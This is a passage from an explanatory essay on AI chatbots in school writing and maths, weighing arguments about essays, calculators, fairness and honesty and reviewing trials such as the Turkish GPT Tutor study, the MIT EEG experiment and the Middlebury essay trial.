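In a May 2022 interview with The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, Sharples asked whether teachers who set assignments that AI can answer are helping students learn. Many critics of schools have since said they are not. They reason that AI doesn't understand novels, so if it can write a passable essay about one, the essay requires no understanding and schools should not set it.

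Warner is among them. He thinks most school essays involve little real writing, and his December 2022 post *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving* says that courses built on formulaic essays "deserve to die". As evidence, he describes a hypothetical offer he used to make to new college students, in which everyone would get an A but the class would never meet and nobody would learn anything. The first time, 60 to 65 per cent said they would accept. Six or seven years later, 85 per cent did. He did not think they were lazy, because school had taught them that the grade was what counted. Christie McMonigal says the same of Australian schools in ADSEI's *Embrace the Process* (2026), and a 2025 opinion piece in Education Week argues that chatbots appeal most to people who see education as a series of steps towards a credential.

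Herman, by contrast, doubted that his pupils would still need the skill that essays teach, in which case even a well-designed essay would be obsolete. He did not think the essay had always been a bad exercise.

Both versions face the objection that a machine's ability to do a task is poor evidence of what a pupil learns by doing it. *Bad Ideas about AI and Writing*, a collection by Basgier, Mills and other writing scholars, rejects the claim that teachers must drop all their writing assignments because AI can do them. The practice-testing experiments support the objection, since a chatbot could have reproduced every passage the students practised recalling. The Latin verse dispute was also about what boys gained from the exercise.

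As AI has improved, the argument for dropping written tasks that AI can do has become weaker for practice work, because schools would now have almost no written tasks left. In 2022, Sharples recommended reflective reports on a student's own research project as something AI could not generate. Today's systems can write such a report from a page of the student's notes.

The argument is much stronger for graded work done at home, where even a good question no longer ensures that the mark reflects the student's own work. Warner's solution was to grade the process as well as the result. He collected notes and drafts, asked students to explain their choices and talked to them individually. He says he had no plagiarism cases in his last decade or so of full-time teaching. But this takes time that few teachers have. The American association of English teachers recommends at most 45 writing students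 per college instructor, while Warner always had at least 65 and sometimes more than 150.

Whether Lena's question was worth setting depends on what she would have done with it without the chatbot. If her teacher wants five paragraphs that each make a point, quote some evidence and explain it, she might have filled them in from a study guide, in which case she loses little at any level by using the chatbot. But she might have started out blaming Jack and found, on rereading the scene with the parachutist, that fear explains more, and the chatbot can write that essay just as well as the first.

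### The calculator

People who are relaxed about AI often say that schools have faced similar technology before. Romero (2023) criticises the comparison with calculators in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*, but quotes the high-school teacher Kelly Gibson and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson in its favour. Devery Rodgers, who teaches educational technology in California, told the New York Amsterdam News (2025) that critics reacted to calculators and search engines with the same alarm. The argument is that calculators took over routine arithmetic and pupils moved on to harder mathematics without losing much, and that chatbots can do the same for writing. Herman once hoped for something like this. He divided his pupils into those still learning grammar, those learning to organise an argument and a few who could work on tone and rhythm, and he wondered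 whether AI might put everyone in the top group.

Researchers have studied calculators for long enough to test the first half of the argument. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to damage basic skills. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, added 53 newer studies and found no harm overall. Hodgen and colleagues report effect sizes from later published versions of both analyses. In the older one, the Grade 4 loss was 0.15 standard deviations, based on seven studies. In the newer one, pupils taught with calculators did arithmetic about as well as others when the test banned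 calculators (0.02 standard deviations lower) and better when it allowed them (0.32 higher).

How teachers used the calculators mattered a lot. In an English project called Calculator-Aware Number, primary schools gave children calculators but also taught them to break numbers up in their heads and to decide for themselves when to use a calculator. These children later understood arithmetic better than a comparison group and used calculators less. In another English study, attainment was lower among pupils whose teachers allowed calculators on most days or hardly ever. Few of the studies checked whether pupils still had their skills months later.

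The reassuring calculator results come from pupils who kept doing arithmetic themselves, so they are not evidence about pupils who have a machine do all their homework. In an exchange about AI in Education Week (2023), the education scholar Jal Mehta agreed with a colleague that beginners in mathematics should not have calculators and that pupils first learning to write should not have ChatGPT. The end of the beginner's stage is harder to identify in writing. Most pupils can do long division by the time they leave primary school, but people keep learning to write into adulthood, and about a third of American students have literacy skills below the basic level.

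Writing also differs from arithmetic in how much of the work a machine can do. A university teacher in Maclean's recalls that when calculators made times tables less important, teachers turned to word problems, which a calculator could not do. That worked because a calculator cannot read. An AI system can solve word problems and write an ambitious essay as easily as a simple one, so teachers cannot get students to do the work again just by setting a harder task.

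Warner also draws a weaker distinction. He says a calculator does the same work as a human, whereas a chatbot picks likely words, which is not what a human writer does. Gavin Moodie, commenting on Hillman's review, pointed out that many people work out 499 × 2 by doubling 500 and subtracting 2, which no calculator does. Moodie is right, but how the machine works matters little here, because the effect on learning depends on which steps the pupil stops taking.

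Rewriting is the closest of Lena's three options to using a calculator, because the chatbot fixes her sentences and leaves the interpretation to her. Asking for ideas is closer to the reverse, because the chatbot does the conceptual part and she does the routine part. Getting the whole text is more like using Photomath, an app that solves a homework problem from a photograph. The calculator comparison matters for practice work and for deciding which exams should allow AI. To support it, researchers would need a result like Ellington's, showing that pupils who had used AI regularly wrote as well as other pupils when neither group could use it, and better when both could. The comparison would fail if the regular users wrote worse without AI.

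### Preparing for work with AI

Jenny Maxwell runs the education business of Superhuman, the company that makes the writing app Grammarly. She told the New York Times that teachers who withhold AI writing tools are in effect telling students that their coursework is irrelevant to the job market. Industry leaders say writing is already the most common use of AI at work. If students will write with AI throughout their careers, and people get good at what they practise, years of practice without it prepare them badly.

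Maxwell sells these tools to schools, which doesn't make her wrong, but doing a job is often a bad way to learn it. In *What Happened When I Tried to Replace Myself with ChatGPT*, a college teacher hears two journalists enthuse about chatbots and notes that they were writing for work, while his students were learning to write. Maxwell concedes part of this when she says students must write well enough to know which of the AI's suggestions to accept. If they can only get that judgement by writing unaided, her argument supports a good deal of unaided practice.

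Skill with a particular tool also goes out of date quickly. To get a list of references from GPT-3, Sharples had to type the heading "References" under the finished essay and submit it again. A pupil who learned such tricks in 2022 would have no use for them now. Cassady Tondorf, a seventeen-year-old interviewed for the same New York Times article, came to the opposite conclusion to Maxwell's about the job market and decided she needed ideas and skills of her own.

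Still, a school that never lets pupils use AI cannot tell an employer how well they use it, so the argument has some force for graded work. The University of Sydney requires some assessments to be held in secure conditions and others to allow AI, so that students can show what they can do with and without it. Maxwell's argument would be weaker if school-leavers trained without AI caught up with experienced users after a few weeks in a job. This seems likely for the whole-text essay, because Lena can learn in a minute to paste a question into a chatbot. She might learn something more lasting from the rewritten essay if she went through the chatbot's changes one by one and rejected the bad ones.

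### Help for pupils who cannot buy it

In May 2022 a student in New Zealand admitted to a student newspaper that they used AI to write their papers. Marche quotes the student as saying that they went to every lecture, did all the reading and knew the material, but felt penalised for not writing eloquently. Many second-language writers could say the same. Graham thinks AI can be especially useful to them and to pupils with disabilities. It also lets pupils who find writing embarrassing get help with a bad first draft without showing it to anyone.

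The fairness argument against banning AI builds on Denise Pope's point that schools never called help from parents and tutors cheating, though better-off pupils get more of it. AI offers similar help for little or no money, so a ban that teachers cannot enforce in the home of a pupil with a tutor protects the advantage better-off pupils already have.

But a good tutor mostly provides explanation and practice, and makes the pupil write the essay. If poorer pupils get finished text while richer pupils keep getting taught, the gap in their skills will widen even as the gap in their homework marks closes. The Bulwark's *Against the Bullshit Machines* quotes Warner's similar worry that meaningful writing will become "the province of a select few". Basgier and colleagues also want fair access to basic knowledge of writing as well as to the tools. Their objection would lose its force if poorer pupils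 with AI at home narrowed the gap on supervised tests taken without it. If that gap grew, the case for AI as a cheap tutor would weaken.

How AI language correction affects the accuracy of a grade depends largely on the subject. When a pupil who arrived in the country two years ago writes about the causes of the First World War, correcting her English may make the mark a better measure of how well she understands the history. In an English essay, the same correction hides part of what the teacher is trying to assess.

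Suppose Lena speaks Polish at home and sits next to a boy whose father teaches English. The father suggests a few reasons why Ralph fails and later corrects the boy's draft. If the school accepts that, it is hard to see why Lena should not ask a chatbot for ideas or corrections. But she can't argue that it's only fair to let the chatbot write her whole essay, because the boy's father did not write his, and the school would object if he had.

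### Honesty

Some people object to machine-written essays even if they do no harm to learning. A pupil who hands in an essay under her own name implies that she wrote it, apart from any help that the rules allow or that she discloses. If a chatbot wrote it, she has misled the teacher, which is dishonest even if she already knew everything in the essay. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), argued that ChatGPT was basically useless for college essays but that using it would be cheating anyway, because nearly every university forbids unauthorised help.

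The New Zealand student did not think using GPT-3 was cheating, because the university's guidelines only banned getting somebody else to do the work and GPT-3 is not a person. This is a quibble about wording, but a more serious argument is that what counts as deception depends on what the reader expects. Chiang gives the example of a greeting card. Nobody feels deceived by the printed verse, because everyone knows the sender did not write it, but copying the verse out by hand as if it were one's own would feel dishonest. Similarly, if teachers came to assume that homework essays were partly machine-written, handing one in would not deceive them.

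Expectations in schools are not that settled. CoSN's *Beyond Cheatbots* showed teachers and pupils four imaginary student requests to ChatGPT for help with an essay against school uniforms. The requests were for two possible opening sentences, an outline, corrections to a paragraph and a list of counterarguments. None was for a finished essay, and in such cases a pupil can sincerely believe she is following the rules while her teacher thinks she is breaking them.

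The honesty argument does not depend on learning, so no finding about learning could count against it. Evidence that teachers already expect AI help, and mark with that in mind, would count against it. The argument applies to practice work, but it matters more for graded work, where the teacher is not the only person misled. Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exam regulator, Ofqual, emphasised learning instead in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), warning pupils that they risk swapping a short-term grade for a longer-term gap. This is Chiang's argument, and it will not persuade a pupil who is confident that she already knows the material.

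Lena may feel that the rewritten essay is honest because the argument is hers, but it still misleads a teacher who gives marks for style. Few teachers would mind the ideas-only essay if the idea had come from a class discussion, and a line at the end naming the chatbot would remove any doubt about its honesty. The whole-text essay is dishonest unless she says where it came from. Chiang imagines a student who hands in a five-page quotation from a book and openly explains that it puts her view better than she could. That student has deceived nobody, but she still has not written an essay.

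## A trial of AI help with maths practice in a Turkish high school

Chiang's forklift argument can be tested. If pupils build skill by doing exercises themselves, those who leave the exercises to a machine should later do worse without it than those who worked alone. The best-known test used maths rather than essays. In autumn 2023, a team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania gave some classes at a large Turkish high school an AI system to practise with, then took it away for an exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the design and results. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

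### Three ways to practise

The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, together covering about 15 per cent of the semester's maths. In each session, the teacher first went over a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means, as they do with marked homework.

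Only the practice period differed between classes. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, so chance decided which pupils got AI. The main analysis leaves out the honours classes, which the school fills differently. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Others got laptops running GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT and built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got GPT Tutor, which had the same window and model but different hidden instructions.

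In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base was given the problem and instructed to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's requests carefully, so it usually gave an answer to pupils who asked for one. GPT Tutor was also given the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3. It was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with as little help as possible and never give the full solution.

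### The results in marks

Reports of the trial usually give results as percentage differences from the average score, on the same test, of pupils who never had AI. In the practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. The table converts these percentages to marks out of 100.

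| Condition | Practice, with AI if provided | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (chat tool) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The problems were hard, and the low average marks make the percentage changes look large. GPT Base raised the practice average of 28.4 by 13.7 marks, or 48 per cent. It lowered the exam average of 32.1 by 5.4 marks, or 17 per cent, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

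The margin of error on the five-mark loss runs from about one mark to about ten. Every version of the analysis shows a loss, but its size depends somewhat on the method. A plain comparison of averages, which the researchers had registered before the trial, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11 per cent, while other versions give losses as high as 6.9. For GPT Tutor the estimate is a loss of 0.4 marks, with a margin of error that includes a gain of about two marks but not a large one.

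AI also narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought the weaker pupils were catching up.

### What pupils typed

The researchers kept every message and sorted the first one each pupil sent about each problem by type. With GPT Base, between 49 and 68 per cent of these first messages, depending on the session, either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. Between 8 and 15 per cent asked for help in solving the problem. The most common type was "What is the answer?", which rose from 29 per cent of first messages in the first session to 36 per cent in the fourth.

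Pupils with GPT Tutor began in much the same way, with 31 per cent pasting in the question. But in the fourth session their most common first message was an attempted answer (24 per cent), followed by a request for help working the problem out (22 per cent). They also sent more messages per problem and spent 13 per cent longer with the program.

GPT Base was an unreliable source for pupils who copied its answers. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 per cent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 per cent of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8 per cent. A pupil who copied everything could therefore expect about half marks, slightly above the group's average of 42 per cent.

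Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did badly in the exam because GPT Base had taught them wrong methods. They matched each exam question to its practice counterpart. If wrong methods were to blame, pupils should have lost most on the questions whose counterparts GPT Base tended to get wrong, but there was no clear sign of that. GPT Base's arithmetic slips also hurt practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils could have caught the slips by checking. Both results suggest that pupils copied without reading closely. The exam comparison is not precise enough to rule out that GPT Base's errors contributed to the poor results.

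In a short survey after each exam, pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than pupils without AI, although they had done worse. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, but they had not. Pupils who misjudge a chat tool's effect in this way are unlikely to give it up on their own.

### How far the result carries

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, did not expect AI to harm learning. He told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that "we tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A 2026 system would get nearly all of the trial's problems right. It isn't obvious how that would change the result, but the team's estimates give a rough idea, because GPT Base was reliable on some problems and very unreliable on others. For a problem it always got right, the estimates imply a gain of about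 36 marks in practice and a loss of 3.5 in the exam, though a loss that small could be due to chance. Copying from a better AI would therefore raise practice marks much more, and would probably still harm learning somewhat.

Pupils took all four exams straight after the practice. In the practice-testing experiments, the benefit of recall often appeared only after a delay, so an immediate exam may understate what pupils lost by copying. It may also have missed a later benefit of the hints. Four sessions are too few to show whether losses build up over a year, and the records of 26,811 pupils in China are a better source on that.

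The school was also unusual. More than three quarters of the pupils in the main sample had two parents with college degrees, and 62 per cent had a private tutor. They practised in class, where an adult made sure they opened nothing else. Maths problems have one right answer, which is easy to copy and mark. The trial is weak evidence about essays, where a pupil can take an idea or a correction from a chatbot and still do much of the work.

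Some other trials have not found harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes one in which neither unrestricted nor guided AI detectably changed scores on an exam taken without AI. In another, people who had ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted orthopaedics exam. Among 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17, an AI system that wrote code raised performance by 1.67 standard deviations during training but made no detectable difference on a test straight afterwards. The Turkish result is good evidence that a plain chat tool can harm learning when pupils have exercises to get through and can gain marks by finishing them, but it doesn't estimate the effect of chatbots on learning in general.

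### The Harvard physics tutor

In the same autumn, the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran a trial at Harvard whose results strongly favoured AI. They published it in 2025, but the figures here are from the preliminary analysis in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The 194 students were taking physics for the life sciences. One week, half of them learned a topic in class while the other half learned it at home from an AI tutor, and the next week they swapped. Because every student tried both methods, differences between students cannot explain the result.

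The AI lessons were compared with a strong class. Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students attempt problems together before the lecturer explains, and Miller described the course as already "very, very well taught". Even so, students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class. Scores rose about twice as much with AI as with the class, which implies a starting score of around 2.8. The AI lessons also took less time, according to The Hechinger Report.

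The Harvard tutor had a lot in common with GPT Tutor. Both ran on OpenAI's models, contained the correct solutions, and were set up to make students try a problem before getting more help. The Harvard tutor also kept its replies to a few sentences, revealed one step at a time and used the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for class. Those refinements may have contributed to its success, but the two tutors were also used for different purposes. The Harvard tutor introduced a topic, and the test measured what students had learned from that introduction. In Turkey a teacher had already explained the topic to everybody, so GPT Tutor could only add to what pupils got from practising with a book.

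The Harvard students were also older and highly selected, and they were supervised over Zoom during the AI lessons, so the trial does not show that they would have used the tutor unprompted. They worked alone and at their own pace with AI but in a group in class, which may explain some of the gain. Kestin would use the tutor to prepare students for classes, not to replace them. In later trials with homework, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

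### Why hints did not raise exam scores

GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but didn't improve their exam scores, which is surprising if pupils learn through practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), a team that also includes Sungu, suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that pupils may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor would not give answers. But the chat logs show that pupils wrote to GPT Tutor more as the sessions went on, which doesn't fit this suggestion well. A simpler explanation is that hints spare pupils part of the thinking. The tutor's instructions allowed a hint to include the next step, and a pupil who solves a problem in five prompted steps hasn't shown that she could choose those steps herself.

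Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to address this in a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. Their maths program had videos, exercises and worked solutions, and they randomly chose which pupils also got an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. They also randomly chose which pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Under that rule, being told one answer helps little, because the pupil still has to answer the next question. Pupils took a short test a week later.

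The AI tutor slowed pupils down by more than a minute and a half per question in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On the delayed test, pupils who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised than pupils who had the rule alone. This difference was marginally significant, and the rule did not clearly improve learning by itself. Philip Oreopoulos, the lead author, told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value". Because the comparison group used the same program without AI, this trial is a more direct test of what a tutor adds than either the Turkish or the Harvard trial.

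A chat-based tutor for a course in mathematical proof was less successful. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that homework scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in the group that got access first, and that the advantage disappeared once everyone had the tutor. Exam scores did not improve.

### Whether pupils take the hints

A tutor that gives hints can only help pupils who talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in the same Tennessee district for two years. The pupils were behind in maths and already had daily remedial sessions. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent these sessions on Khan Academy, an online maths platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them answers. Pupils in other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software.

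Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A gain of that size would have been hard to detect in the Turkish trial. But it is about what Khan Academy exercises produce without AI, perhaps because pupils used Khanmigo little and seldom discussed the maths with it. Although 96 per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

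Pupils had to click to open Khanmigo for most of the trial. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, so the click was not the only obstacle. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at Wharton who built a tutor that adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the student, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know", and so cannot ask the right questions. In a British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils did not have to ask for help. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the maths platform Eedi opened a chat with a tutor, either a person or Google's LearnLM model with a person checking its messages. Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils did at least as well with the supervised AI as with a human tutor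 alone. Pupils could still cancel the chat and get a fixed hint instead.

AI companies now offer hints inside their ordinary chatbots. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, using hidden instructions to make the model ask questions and guide students in steps. GPT Tutor used the same method, but also had a teacher's solution and notes for each problem. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study with over 300 college students preparing for two exams. Those offered study mode scored about 15 per cent higher than the comparison group in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The comparison group used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. The study shows that study mode can help students more than searching the web in at least one subject, but it cannot show whether study mode is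 better for learning than ordinary ChatGPT, and pupils have to choose between those two.

Ordinary ChatGPT is also easier to use than study mode. When Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, asked study mode for help with the word "synecdoche", it gave him several questions and a quiz before he could reply. He pointed out that nothing stops a frustrated or bored student from switching back to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says that the company plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models. That would make direct answers harder to get from ChatGPT, though not from its competitors.

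There is a little evidence that pupils can come to value hints. After each exam in Turkey, the researchers asked pupils how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have AI help. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base would give up about two minutes more than those who had practised without AI, and pupils who had used GPT Tutor would give up nearly four minutes more. But GPT Tutor was also more reliable than GPT Base, and its users could not swap it for a program that just gave the answer. A school can prevent such a swap during a lesson by locking its laptops, but not when a pupil does homework on a phone.

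## Two essay-writing experiments with different results

Two American experiments with university students give more direct evidence about essays than the Turkish maths trial, but their results seem to conflict. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people who wrote short essays with ChatGPT showed less coordinated brain activity than people who wrote unaided, and had trouble quoting what they had just written. At Middlebury College in Vermont, students who could use ChatGPT for an essay on an unfamiliar topic knew more about the topic afterwards than students who could not.

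### The MIT experiment

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students at universities around Boston, the search group used Google without its AI-written answers, and each essay took twenty minutes. The questions came from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and one was whether we should always think before we speak. Everyone wrote three essays in three sessions, staying in the same group. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

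The participants wore electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the tiny voltage changes that brain activity causes at the scalp. Researchers split this signal into slower and faster frequency bands, such as theta, alpha and beta, and look within each band for pairs of electrodes whose signals are statistically linked. For example, if changes at the back of the head regularly come just before changes at the front, researchers treat the two places as connected.

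The unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, followed by the search group and then the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. When asked to quote from what they had just written, they did significantly worse than the other two groups, which did about equally well. Two English teachers helped to score the essays. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the research, told the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) that the essays written with ChatGPT were "very homogenous".

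### What brain connectivity can show

People who let ChatGPT do part of the writing have less to do themselves, so their brain activity should differ from that of people writing unaided. The recordings are reasonable evidence that the ChatGPT group approached the task differently, and probably did less of the planning and phrasing. This fits Chiang's forklift argument, but the recordings cover only the task itself, so they don't measure any lasting effect on learning.

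Connectivity is ambiguous even as a measure of effort. Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that lower connectivity could come from shifts in attention, a change of strategy or a lack of motivation.

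They also point out that the MIT team counted "significant connections", meaning links that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. Suppose the link between two electrodes has a strength of 0.50 among unaided writers and 0.45 among ChatGPT users. If that difference passes the statistical test, the unaided group is credited with a significant connection and the ChatGPT group is not, although the link is strong in both. A low count therefore does not mean that a group had weak brain connectivity. By the commentators' reading, the ChatGPT group even had more significant connections than the unaided group in the beta band.

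### Other criticisms of the MIT experiment

Stanković and colleagues estimate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is strict, since many researchers settle for 80 per cent, but 54 participants is still far short. Some of the comparisons between essays on a particular topic used only two to four essays per group.

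The number of tests makes the small sample more of a problem. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 analyses of electrode pairs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about fifty "significant" results even if no real differences existed. The team says it corrected for this when it made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not work out which results it had corrected or how strictly.

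For schools, the quoting test matters more than the brain recordings, because it at least measures something people could do after writing. The critics object that reciting a sentence is different from understanding an argument. The researchers also asked participants what they had argued, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. Stanković and colleagues further object to the idea in the paper's subtitle that people who rely on a tool build up a "cognitive debt". They say the search group should then have shown some of this debt, but it quoted as well as the unaided group. This objection is less convincing because the search engine gave no AI answers, so the searchers still composed the text they had to quote.

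The most alarming claim came from the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start, as if using ChatGPT had a lasting effect. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, noted that only 18 people took part and that they were rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may need different mental work from a new one. No group returned to an old topic with the same tool as before, so the study can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. The former unaided writers also showed more connectivity once they had ChatGPT, the opposite of what Green would have expected. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper's results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays better in this session, while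 its discussion reports that the other group did.

Many people read the experiment as proof that ChatGPT damages the brain. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "brain damage", none of which, they said, appeared in the paper. Their request to avoid "impact negatively" is harder to reconcile with their own abstract, which says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. In that time, these users spent only an hour writing with ChatGPT, on three essays of twenty minutes each.

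### The Middlebury experiment

In spring 2025, the economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes ran a randomised trial with 211 Middlebury undergraduates. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describes this trial and also reviews the trials with orthopaedics students and young programmers. For each time slot, the economists randomly assigned students to one of two computer labs, then randomly chose which lab could use AI.

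Each student got one of three technical topics: blockchain (the record-keeping method behind Bitcoin), carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Few knew much about them, and on a short test at the start they answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. One carbon-capture question asked whether the most serious barrier was technical, economic or political, and why. Everyone had a link to an introductory text. In one lab, students also had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, and about 70 per cent of them used it. In the other, students could use Google but not AI.

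Everyone then put the resources away and answered five new multiple-choice questions. About a week later they came back to answer ten more questions and write a 20-minute essay on a second question about the same topic, all without AI. The researchers had not told them to expect another test, and only 5 per cent had looked anything up in between.

Students without AI got 56.3 per cent right on the first test, and students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, students without AI got 50.0 per cent right, and those with access scored 3.9 points higher. These gains of 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations are large compared with those in most educational experiments, although the later lead is about four-tenths of a question on a ten-question test. The averages include students who had access to ChatGPT but did not use it. Among those who used it because they were allowed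 to, the estimated gain on the first test was 0.41 standard deviations.

The figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. In the March version, the gain was 0.25 standard deviations at first and 0.27 a week later, so the full gain seemed to last. The July version also gave 0.27 for the later test. All three versions analyse the same experiment, so the changes give some idea of how much the results depend on choices in the analysis.

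| Result | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after, gain from AI access | 0.27 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Test a week later, without AI | 0.27 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Quality of first essay, AI allowed | 0.17 SD | 0.34 SD |
| Quality of second essay, without AI | 0.20 SD | 0.24 SD |
| AI users who mainly worked with it | 49% | 61% |
| AI users who mainly had it do the work | 32% | 9% |
| AI users who did both | 8% | 27% |

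The result of the immediate test hardly changed between the July and October versions, but the later gain became less certain. If AI access made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as October's about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for July's. The first essay's gain doubled, perhaps partly because the October analysis leaves out 23 graders who failed a comprehension check. A language model sorted the students' chats into the categories at the bottom of the table, and the large changes in those figures between versions suggest that the categories are not clearly separated.

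### What students did with ChatGPT

Of the students with access, 56 per cent asked ChatGPT to explain something and 29 per cent asked it to draft text. The share of first essays flagged by AI-detection software was 22 percentage points higher for these students than for the other group, but the difference disappeared in the second essays. Graders who did not know who had used AI rated their first essays higher. In the July analysis, these essays were also about 9 per cent longer and slightly easier to read, though chance could explain both. They were no more alike than essays written without AI, unlike those in Kosmyna's MIT study.

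Total working time did not change, but students with access spent 5.3 percentage points less of it on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes treat this shift as one reason for the gain, but the shift was small. Students spent about 33 minutes on average learning about the topic and writing the essay, so those with access moved less than two minutes from writing to reading and searching. ChatGPT's explanations probably mattered more. Students with access also enjoyed the task about 11 per cent more on the researchers' scale, which may have kept their attention on it.

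AI access mostly moved students from the lower middle to the upper middle of the score range and had little effect on the number who did very badly or very well. In the July analysis, the quarter of students with the lowest SAT scores gained only 0.06 standard deviations, while the second-highest quarter gained 0.40. Each quarter contains only about fifty students, so these figures are rough. Even the weakest students at Middlebury are strong by the standards of an ordinary school, so if these results hold up, they cast doubt on the hope that a chatbot can replace a tutor for poorer pupils who cannot afford one.

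Students who had ChatGPT do the work showed the least lasting benefit. In the July version of the paper, their first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they were only 0.02 ahead. Students who used it mainly for explanations had almost no advantage in the first essay (0.05) and a larger one in the second (0.22), although the second figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The October version shows much the same pattern, but only 9 per cent of its AI users had ChatGPT do the work, so the result for that group rests on roughly seven people.

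Students allowed to use AI for the essay, whether or not they used it, were more likely to cheat on the first test by looking things up, and 9.6 percentage points more of them admitted it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they left out everyone who admitted cheating, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, supervisors saw no cheating and no students admitted any, so the smaller gain on that test is better evidence of learning.

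### Why both results can be right

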